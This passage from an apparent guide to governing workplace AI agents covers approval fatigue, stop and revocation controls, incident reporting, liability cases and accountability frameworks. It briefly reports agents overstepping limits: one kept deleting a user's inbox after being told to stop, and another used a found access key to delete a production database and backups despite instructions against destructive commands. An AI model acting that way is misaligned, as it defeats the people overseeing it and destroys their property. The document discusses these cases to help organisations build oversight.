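$$30 \times 8 \times 2 = 480 \text{ minutes} = 8 \text{ hours}$$

One person would have to spend the whole working day on approvals, without a break. Most people would speed up instead. In a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to decide on 18 actions, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the 240 requests would take a manageable 32 minutes, but the reviews would be worth much less.

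Reducing the number of approval requests is safer than rushing through them. If each agent needed approval only once a day, careful review would take one hour a day. IMDA reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reduced the burden by letting developers run some commands in a sandbox without asking for approval.

### How carefully people review requests

In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% reported taking extra care when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain privileges. Both figures are self-reported, and the results from experiments are worse.

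Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approver who spent two minutes on each request would get through 50 in an hour and 40 minutes.

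Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. However, Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and a check trained to spot destructive commands may have no basis for making a business decision, such as whether to tell a supplier the delivery date this week.

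In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so a company that relies on approval prompts should check that they still appear. In Claude Code, auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If this happens at night, the agent has to wait for someone to approve its actions.

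Yan tested 113 people without a software background, using a simulated assistant that attempted seven actions beyond its task. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. A third of that group let the assistant read private messages. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second group's rules determined which requests they saw. But choosing "ask" did not guarantee a careful decision later.

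Reviewers also struggle to find defects in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed defects that produced no warning, even though they felt confident. An approval request should therefore come with a check that can visibly fail, such as one that shows a red warning when the supplier's address is not on the approved list.

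*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, users could not judge the request because the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that people think harder about plans, though they may just have more opinions about them. The difference is a reason to ask for approval of the plan first, and then only for actions that the plan leaves open. The plan should list the assumptions behind it, because *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) identifies assumptions as one of the difficulties in checking an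 agent's work.

### Measuring whether approval still works

IMDA recommends regular audits of the reviewers to counter automation bias. A company can track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few rejections or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them. The company can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and should check that reviewers know enough about the subject.

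A low rejection rate may also mean that the agent is good. To find out, the company can plant faulty requests that the system will never carry out, such as an email to a supplier that doesn't exist. Five a month would be enough to reveal a serious problem, because a reviewer who normally catches 90% of faults would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Article 26 will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many requests one person may handle or will apply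 to an ordinary launch agent, which isn't high-risk.

### Four ways to stop the agent

A company can halt a session, disable a routine, revoke the agent's identity or remove the agent from a channel. In Claude Tag, these have different effects, according to Anthropic's documentation:

| Action | What it ends | What remains | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press Stop in a channel thread | The work under way in that thread | The session and its context; other threads; routines | Channel members, but not guests |
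| Disable a routine | Its future runs | The results of earlier runs | Any channel member, by asking Claude |
| Delete the bundle that holds the credentials | Access through those credentials, wherever they applied | Memory, routines and transcripts | An Owner or, in most cases, a Claude Tag admin |
| Remove Claude from the channel | Reading and posting there | Memory and routines, on record | Someone in the channel, with a Slack command |

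Choosing the wrong control can leave the problem in place. If a weekly summary sends wrong figures to the sales team, pressing Stop ends only the current run, so someone also has to disable the routine. Members do this by asking Claude, so they should then confirm that the routine is off by asking for a list of active routines or having an Owner check the administration page.

Any member can also add Claude back to a channel after it has been removed, which restores its old notes and routines, including the faulty one. To keep Claude out, an Owner or a Claude Tag admin has to turn off the switch for that channel. In channels shared by several workspaces, even the organisation-wide switch stops only new conversations, and existing threads and routines can continue.

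Two more drastic options are to remove a channel's "scope", which is its entry in Claude's settings, and to uninstall the app in Slack. Both destroy evidence by deleting memory and routines as well as transcripts, so neither is a good first response to an incident.

The person on call also needs the right permissions before anything goes wrong. If only two Owners can revoke access and both are asleep, the company can't revoke it. Colleagues may not be able to stop a task either. According to Anthropic, when Claude uses Jordan's personal connectors in a channel, only Jordan sees the Stop button for that task.

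### Testing revocation on a running thread

A change in the settings doesn't always affect work that has already begun. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a thread keeps the skills, plugins and custom instructions it started with. If an administrator adds "never email suppliers" to a channel's instructions on Wednesday, the rule applies to new threads but not to one that started on Monday. Because a thread can resume whenever someone replies, the older thread may follow the old instructions for weeks.

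But the system checks connectors and domain rules on each request, so a change to them should also apply in Monday's thread. However, Anthropic says running sessions may keep a revoked credential "for a short window" after an administrator deletes a bundle, and doesn't say how long. Revocation also can't remove from the session what Claude has already read.

A company should therefore time the revocation itself:

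1. In a test channel, ask Claude to read a harmless file in a connected system once a minute.
2. After ten minutes, delete the bundle and note the time.
3. Find the last successful read in the connected system's log.
4. Repeat the test by disabling Claude's service account in the connected system, which the company controls directly.

The fourth step may give a different result because some systems accept an access token until it expires, even after someone has disabled the account. The company should also test changes to instructions by starting a thread, then adding a harmless rule and checking whether the thread follows it.

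OpenAI's November 2026 document *Managing frontier AI risk* states that a central system can stop model output in the company's own research jobs within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time. The figure excludes the time before anyone gives the order. If a person needs an hour to notice the problem, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total delay. Anthropic's documentation gives no comparable time for Claude Tag.

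Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported that month. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Even a well-trained model may not stop when told. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A company therefore needs at least one way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying, such as disabling its service account.

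### What the company can undo

Stopping an agent can leave its work half done. If Claude is replacing a price in forty documents and someone stops it after twenty, the company's documents will show two different prices. Someone has to find out how much of the work was done before restarting or reversing any of it.

The company can restore some things to their earlier state, such as a document with a version history or a database with a backup. For others, it can only take a second action to limit the harm, such as sending the supplier a correction or asking for a payment back. It can't undo a disclosure, because the supplier has already read the delivery date.

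Even reversible changes become harder to undo with time. Suppose Claude put the wrong price into 40 documents on Monday, and colleagues have since edited 12 of them. The company can restore the other 28, but restoring those 12 would erase the colleagues' work, so someone has to correct them by hand. If a colleague has copied the price into a budget, no version history will show the copy.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rollback mechanisms that restore a version of the agent known to behave well. This prevents new mistakes, but to repair mistakes the agent has already made, the company has to prepare before the work starts, for instance by having Claude edit copies instead of originals. A mail server could also hold Claude's outgoing messages for 30 minutes so that people have time to cancel one during working hours.

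### Finding everything a faulty session touched

The search should begin at the moment the error entered the work, which may be days before anyone noticed it. For a Claude Tag session, the company would need to check:

- the transcript, and those of any sessions it started;
- the logs of every connected system, under Claude's service account;
- messages that Claude posted in other channels;
- web pages it published, which stay online after the session ends;
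- routines it set up and channels it began to follow;
- notes it saved to memory.

Every thread in a channel uses the same service accounts, so if Claude worked on three threads in one day, an investigator has to work out which thread each action in the connected systems' logs came from. Anthropic archives sessions that Claude stops using, so their transcripts remain available unless they are deleted, either when a retention period ends or for another reason.

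### Correcting the agent's memory

According to Anthropic, any member of a channel can tell Claude to correct or forget one of the channel's notes. Private channels can't add to the workspace notes, so a team in a private channel that notices a mistake in a workspace note should ask an Owner to edit or delete it.

If a note gives the wrong date, replacing it with a correction is safer than deleting it, because Claude may find the old date again in earlier transcripts. The correction could read, "The delivery date is 21 May; ignore the earlier date of 14 May." The team should make this change before it restarts any routine that uses the date. Someone should check the note a week later, because anyone in the channel can change it again.

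### When the company must report an incident

No general law requires companies to report an agent's mistakes. The duty depends on what the agent did and what kind of company uses it:

- **Personal data.** Under the GDPR, the company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, so a company should check the current text.
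- **High-risk AI.** From December 2027, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. The provider's usual 15 days to report shrink to ten after a death, and to two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Essential services.** The EU's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Companies there must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.
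- **Finance.** EU financial firms must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after they become aware of it.
- **Listed companies.** In the United States, they must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

These deadlines are another reason to export transcripts immediately, because the company has to describe the incident before it finishes investigating. If Claude's email to the wrong supplier mentioned Jordan's hospital stay, it would be a personal data breach involving health information. If the email contained only a delivery date, probably none of these duties would apply, but a confidentiality agreement might still require the company to tell the supplier whose date was disclosed.

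## Deciding who answers for what the agent did

After Claude's email reveals one supplier's delivery date to another, the supplier whose date leaked may want compensation, and the head of Jordan's department will want someone to explain the mistake and prevent a repeat. Courts usually decide which organisation is liable for compensation, but the company has to decide for itself who answers to the department head, preferably before anything goes wrong.

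### Who could have prevented the email

Jordan, Sam and a third colleague had each given Claude part of the instruction. The third colleague wrote "send them the new delivery date". In all, at least seven parties contributed to what followed.

| Candidate | What they could know when Claude sent the email | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the provider | How the model tends to fail, but not which supplier was the right one | The model, the product's defaults and its built-in checks |
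| Slack, the chat platform | That people were giving Claude instructions | Claude's connection to Slack, but not the mail system |
| Jordan's employer, the deployer | Its contracts and its own rules for the agent | Whether Claude could send email at all, and whether a person had to approve it |
| The administrator | Which accounts Claude could use, but probably not the task | The email account, if someone raised the alarm |
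| Jordan, who asked | The original task, but not the change if he had left the thread | The Stop button, while he was watching |
| Sam and the third colleague | Their own instructions, including whom "them" meant | Their wording, and the Stop button |
| The manager who owns the purchasing process | That a wrong date could harm a supplier | The approval rules, but not a session in a private channel she hasn't joined |

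The third colleague had the information that would have prevented the mistake and could have supplied it by typing one name. The employer had the most control because it could have required approval for every outside email. Neither could have stopped Claude in the second before it sent this one.

In faster incidents, almost all the useful decisions are made before the incident starts. *Nine Seconds*, an article by the law firm Wilk Auslander, describes how an agent met a routine obstacle on 24 April 2026, found an access key in a configuration file and used it to delete a company's production database and all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to press a stop button. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the agent had been explicitly told not to run destructive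 commands. An inquiry would have to establish who left the key in the file, who gave the key so much power and who kept the backups within its reach, and these could be three people at two companies.

### How the frameworks divide the duties

Under Singapore's framework, the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA describes a value chain of model developers, platform providers, tooling providers, system providers, deployers and end users. One organisation can have several of these roles. With Claude Tag, Anthropic develops the model and provides the system, Jordan's employer deploys it, and Jordan and Sam are end users.

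Within the deploying organisation, IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups:

- **Decision makers**, such as directors and department heads, set the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems.
- **Product teams** design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it.
- **Cybersecurity teams** set minimum safeguards and test them by simulating attacks.
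- **Users** follow the rules, attend training and report faults promptly.

A company that buys its agent may have no product team, since the vendor does much of the product work. But somebody still has to test the agent in the company's own channels and monitor it afterwards. Unless the company assigns this work, it will probably fall to the administrator who connected the accounts, who may think the job ended there.

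One of IMDA's case studies is more specific about who is responsible for what. The accounting and consulting firm PwC built a system in Singapore in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, including for human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, while the developers maintain the system and handle changes to the model. Users must check and approve each draft before using it.

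PwC's arrangement works partly because a person reads every draft before anyone relies on it, but nobody did that for Claude's email. IMDA's four groups also don't settle who is responsible when three users have each changed the same task.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, responsibility becomes diffuse because agents keep scattered logs and can start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and pass work down long chains that their operators don't always see. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They don't say who should be responsible, so a company could follow this advice by naming almost anyone.

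### Liability for tools and staff

Employers generally have to compensate outsiders for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but they can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the employee was acting for private purposes. A company cannot use that defense when its equipment causes harm, although the injured party may have to prove that the company used the equipment carelessly.

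AI agents are not legal persons, so courts have tended to treat them as equipment. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* predicts that Australian courts will regard an agent as part of the organisation's IT systems, so a company could not disclaim responsibility for its actions as it might for a rogue employee's. The company could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or too remote. Directors may also be personally liable if they don't take reasonable care to manage the risks.

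*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early and much-cited case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

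The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* is well known but has limited value as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada neither explained its argument nor produced the contract it relied on. The tribunal also based liability on negligence, so a company that had tested its agent thoroughly could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

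Two German courts went further in May 2026. On 12 May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing directors as medical specialists. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on correct information. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify could sufficiently control, as the company had shown by adding a filter that stopped the false answers. The court prohibited the claims, but the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

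This reasoning would be awkward for Jordan's employer, which can't retrain Claude but can take away the email account or require approval. The Hamm court considered similar powers enough.

On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check them. But Google both built and deployed the system, so the ruling doesn't show which company would be liable if one built the system and another deployed it.

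In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) places the Munich case in an older dispute about carriers and publishers. Unlike a publisher such as a newspaper, which answers for what it prints, a carrier such as a phone company doesn't answer for what its customers say. In the supplier case, Slack looks like a carrier because it passed on the colleagues' instructions and didn't help write the email.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision comparable to the Canadian and Hamm cases as of June. It describes those cases as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable (without proof of carelessness) for what their website chatbots tell consumers. In July, a US court refused to end a defamation suit over statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026),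 but the ruling only allows the case to continue.

Under California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault.

#### Promises and break-ins

An agent can also commit the company to a contract. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) examines a US statute under which a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If Claude's email had ordered 500 units, the supplier could argue that the company had to pay for them. Courts would still have to decide whether the agent's action counted as the company's own. They will probably ask whether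 the company authorised it, according to PYMNTS's summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. A service account with permission to send purchase orders would be strong evidence for the supplier.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser whose assistant shopped on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity. It reasoned that the assistant was a tool and that, under the federal anti-hacking law, the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for AI agents, as ZwillGen reports.

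Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses how much the decision depended on the product's design. The user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, sent every request to Amazon. Claude Tag's requests leave from a sandbox that Anthropic runs, and several people may have directed them, so a court could reach a different result. The ruling also left website owners free to enforce their terms of service, so a company whose agent collects prices from a supplier's site should read that site's terms.

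### When the provider has to pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for people to claim against software makers. It treats software as a product, including AI supplied over the internet. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Claude Tag launched in June, so whether the directive covers it may depend on a later update counting as a substantial modification.

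The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control, and they can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive would not help the supplier, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover business losses, such as those from a leaked delivery date. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, so a customer might have a claim if an agent at a photo service deleted her family pictures. A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

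If the email had also mentioned Jordan's hospital stay, he could seek compensation under the GDPR. His employer would be the main defendant. Anthropic would be liable only if it had broken its own duties as a processor or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. If both were responsible for the same damage, Jordan could claim the full amount from either, and the companies would then divide the cost.

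US product liability law developed around physical objects, but Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* says some claims about agents may fit it. Providers may also face claims under other laws. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

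Congress may change who is liable for an agent's actions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability that would cover both makers and users of advanced models. Neither proposal is law, so a company signing a contract today should not count on them.

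#### Contracts and insurance

A deployer that has compensated an outsider may try to recover the money from its provider, but their contract usually limits the amount. According to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI on his own website, a standard vendor contract caps damages at twelve months of fees. Under that cap, a company that pays $100,000 a year and loses $2 million through the agent's mistake would recover at most 5% of its loss. The outsider never signed the contract, so the cap would not limit a claim it brought directly against the provider.

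IMDA advises companies to clarify each side's obligations in the contract, particularly on security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the company should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. A small customer may not be able to change the terms, but it can give the agent less to do.

Insurance may not cover the rest. Goryachev cites a March 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers wrote older policies without considering AI failures such as invented answers or models that drift over time. Some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which would bar claims arising from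 almost any use of AI.

Two of a company's policies can therefore differ in what they cover. Before an agent starts emailing outsiders, the company should ask its insurer in writing whether it is covered if the agent leaks information, makes an unauthorised promise or deletes data.

### One owner, or someone to blame

None of this law specifies whom the company should put in charge of the agent. Many governance specialists would name one human owner for each agent, because when a whole team shares responsibility, each member can assume that somebody else is checking. A named owner can receive alerts and answer the investigator's questions, and has a reason to object when an administrator wants to add a powerful tool. PwC's use case owner role is an example of this approach, although IMDA's broader advice lets a company tie an agent to a department.

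Critics reply that an owner who can't see or stop the work is only someone to blame. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control can likewise absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and the company behind it. The Governance Institute of Australia raises Elish's idea when it asks who takes responsibility for an agent that goes wrong.

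Both sides could cite the case of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber. The driver had a brake pedal and had been looking at her phone, so she was partly responsible. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation bias, and punishing the driver did nothing to correct those failings.

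Britain's rules for senior bankers offer a compromise. Since 2016, regulators have been able to hold a named manager responsible for a breach in her area, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A manager who lacked the information or power to act would have a defence. The same rule would suit an agent's owner and would encourage her to demand access to the records before accepting the role.

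### A routine whose author has left

Suppose that in his private channel, Jordan sets up a routine that emails a delivery schedule to a supplier every Friday. He leaves the company in March. Under the December rules for Claude Tag, the routine continues, and its notices still go to Jordan. In May, the team moves its schedule to a new document, but Claude keeps sending dates from the old one.

A policy that every agent must have one owner doesn't prevent this. On paper, Claude has an owner, perhaps the administrator who installed it, but she knows nothing about the Friday emails. If the policy also covers routines, the owner of this one is Jordan, who no longer works there. The company could automatically transfer his routines to his former manager. But if she isn't in the channel, she would be the kind of owner the critics describe, because she couldn't read the results or ask Claude to disable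 the routine, and she wouldn't receive the notices.

Leaving the routine without an owner works no better. Any of the 18 remaining members could disable it, but none has a reason to check whether the dates are still right, so the supplier may be the first to notice a wrong one.

The routine needs someone to look after it, even though the critics are right that a name in a register doesn't give anyone control. That problem comes from designing the role badly. The company should name an owner only if that person can read the results and stop the work. If nobody who can do both accepts the role, the routine should stop.

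### A workable assignment

For the Friday emails, the company could divide the work like this:

| Part | Who or what | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sam, who is in the channel and deals with the supplier | Access to the results and notices, the power to change or disable the routine, and time to check it |
| Reviewer | A colleague in purchasing who does not report to Sam | Copies of the emails and the current schedule, to compare a sample each month |
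| Stop authority | Sam in working hours, and the person on call at other times | Permission to disable Claude's email account, which they have tested |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the last renewal | A rule that the routine stops unless Sam renews it |

Sam should accept the role in writing, and the company should let him refuse if he lacks the time or access. He answers for choosing the right document, reading the notices and acting on problems. If Claude sends a wrong date despite reasonable checks, the company still has to deal with the supplier, but it has no good reason to discipline Sam.

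The reviewer should be someone other than Sam, who may have stopped noticing errors in a routine he sees every week. Whoever has the authority to stop the agent shouldn't need to prove a fault first. Pausing a correct email for a day usually does little harm, so the company should make clear that it won't blame anyone for a pause made in good faith.

At each renewal, Sam would confirm that the supplier still needs the email, that the source document is current and that the routine still needs its access. The administrator who granted the access would check that the access hasn't grown. If Sam leaves at a random point in the 90 days, the routine runs without an owner for 45 days on average and sends six or seven more emails. If the company compares its list of owners with the personnel department's list of leavers every week, the routine would run for at most seven days before someone paused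 it or took it over.

The company has to keep its own register of current owners, and an administrator has to compare it with the routines on Claude's administration page. In small companies, one person may have to be both owner and on-call contact, but the reviewer should still be someone else.

For ordinary requests, the thread's owner can take the same role until the task ends. If a colleague changes the task, that colleague answers for the instruction, and the thread's owner answers for confirming it. In the original supplier case, the third colleague should have named the supplier, and the company should have required someone to approve the email. Work that Claude starts on its own has no requester, so a named owner of the channel should answer for it. If nobody wants that role, a member can switch off Claude's automatic responses in that channel.

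## One five-day task tested against the frameworks

A company can follow a framework's advice on access, records and monitoring and still be unprepared for a particular piece of work. The fictional case below illustrates how a failure could unfold. Its numbers are invented and don't indicate how often such failures happen.

A company's purchasing team has a private channel with 12 members and an AI agent that can read contracts and email suppliers. At 6 p.m. on a Monday, a buyer named Mara asks the agent to compare the quarter's invoices with the orders and write to suppliers about any differences. The task should take 96 hours, ending on Friday evening. The agent sends four messages an hour, and each also states when the company will pay. Suppliers' replies go to the agent's mailbox, which nobody else reads regularly.

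On Tuesday morning, Mara's colleague Felix tells the agent to include invoices from a warehouse the company has just bought. At 2 p.m., 20 hours into the task, the agent reads a contract that gives the company 60 days to pay one of the warehouse's suppliers. It saves a note to its memory that the company pays all suppliers after 60 days, although the others allow only 30. From then on, every message it sends contains a wrong date, while the progress report in the channel looks normal. At 8 a.m. on Thursday, hour 62, a third member, Ines, happens to open the mailbox and finds a supplier's complaint.

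If someone discovers the mistake at hour $t$, the number of wrong messages is:

$$N = 4(t - 20)$$

By hour 62, the agent has sent 168 messages since making the mistake. Someone comparing recent messages with the contracts every 12 hours would have found it at hour 24, after 16 messages. The timing here favours the 12-hour check, because the mistake occurs only four hours before one. If the mistake could begin at any moment, the check would find it after 24 messages on average and 48 at worst, provided the person checking recognised the wrong date.

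### How the frameworks answer six questions

Someone investigating the messages would want to know who authorised the task, what the agent read, when the failure began, when someone could have known about it, who could stop the agent and who is accountable for the result. For each question, a framework may require an answer, recommend one or not address it.

The comparison uses version 1.5 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA and the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which has headings but no numbered clauses. For NIST, it uses the *AI RMF Core* (2023), which is the list of outcomes at the centre of NIST's risk framework, and the draft paper on agent identity by Booth and colleagues. The clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001 come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024),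 whose text is identical.

Only ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act contain requirements, and a company can leave out the ISO controls marked "A" in the table if it justifies doing so. Mara's task is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the last column shows what the Act would require if it were.

| Question | Singapore framework | Joint agency guidance | NIST documents | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, if high-risk |
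|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task? | Recommends recording delegated authority (2.1.2) | Recommends signed instructions ("Privileges and authentication") | No provision in the Core; the draft paper asks how to do it | No provision for individual tasks | No provision |
| What did the agent read? | Recommends logging each step (2.3.3) | Recommends logging the information retrieved ("Monitoring and auditing") | No provision in the Core; the draft paper proposes tracking data sources | Requires event logs (A.6.2.8) and a process for recording where data came from (A.7.5) | Requires event logs, but not a list of everything read (Art. 12) |
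| When did the failure begin? | Recommends tracing steps to find points of failure (2.3.3) | Recommends root-cause analysis ("Leverage system-theoretic approaches") | Recommends tracking errors (Manage 4.3) | Requires the company to determine causes (10.2) | Requires logs that help identify risks (Art. 12) |
| When could someone have known? | Recommends alerts and regular audits, with no maximum delay (2.3.3) | Recommends real-time monitoring, with no maximum delay ("Monitoring and auditing") | Recommends metrics that reflect response times, with no maximum (Measure 2.6) | Requires a monitoring schedule, which the company chooses (9.1) | Requires monitoring, with no fixed interval (Art. 26) |
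| Who could stop the agent? | Recommends a way to take it offline (2.1.2) and a human contact (2.4.2) | Recommends the ability to interrupt a task ("Oversight mechanisms") | Recommends assigning responsibility for deactivation (Manage 2.4) | Requires a response to the fault, but no named person (10.2) | Requires a means of stopping it (Art. 14) and overseers with authority (Art. 26) |
| Who answers for the result? | Recommends dividing responsibilities (2.2.1) | Recommends assigning responsibility for errors ("Human in the loop") | Recommends documented roles (Govern 2.1) | Requires assigned responsibilities (5.3) | Requires assigned overseers (Art. 26), but leaves compensation to other law |

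### Who authorised the task

Mara started the task, but Felix's addition led the agent to the misleading contract. If the company had recorded delegated authority as IMDA recommends, the investigator would at least find Mara's name.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands and instructions. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, so a signature on the second instruction would be strong evidence that it came from Felix's account. It would not show whether Felix was entitled to change Mara's task, and none of the five frameworks has a rule for deciding that.

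The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions "required approvals" (B.9.2), but these concern the decision to use an AI system. The company could approve the purchasing agent in January and comply without recording who gave it this task in June.

### What the agent read

The joint agency guidance helps most here. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and monitoring its "memory interactions". With those records, the investigator could see that the agent opened the warehouse contract at 2 p.m. and saved the note.

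ISO/IEC 42001 would also help if the company applied it carefully. Control A.7.5 requires a process for recording the provenance of data used in an AI system. Under the accompanying guidance, B.7.5, this record can cover how the data was created, updated, summarised or validated. The agent's note is a faulty summary of a contract, so the company could have required every note to link to its source. But the standard's requirements and controls do not mention agent memory, and a company might apply A.7.5 only to its databases.

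IMDA defines logging broadly enough to include memory, but advises companies to prioritize high-risk activities, such as financial transactions and changes to database records. Saving a note about payment terms looks harmless, so a company following this advice could keep detailed records of all 168 emails but no record of the note that caused them.

One of IMDA's case studies suggests how to prevent the mistake. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a customer's documents. During development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it used expired documents or old questionnaires based on them. The team linked related documents and labelled them with details such as topic, location, version and expiry date, so that the system would select only relevant, current ones. Letting the purchasing agent take payment terms only from the contract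 of the supplier it was writing to would have prevented it from using one supplier's term for everyone. The case study does not report how many errors remained.

### When the failure began

The complaint Ines finds shows one wrong message, but not when the problem started. To find that out, the investigator has to trace the date in the message back to the note.

Under clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, when a "nonconformity" occurs, the company must determine its causes and check whether similar ones exist. The standard defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, which can include an expectation that is "generally implied". Suppliers can reasonably expect a message about payment to contain the right date, so a wrong date could count as a nonconformity. The company would then have to look for the other 167 messages, not just apologise to the supplier who complained.

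NIST also recommends communicating errors to the people affected (Manage 4.3), which here means the suppliers who received the wrong dates. Some of them may have changed their own financial plans.

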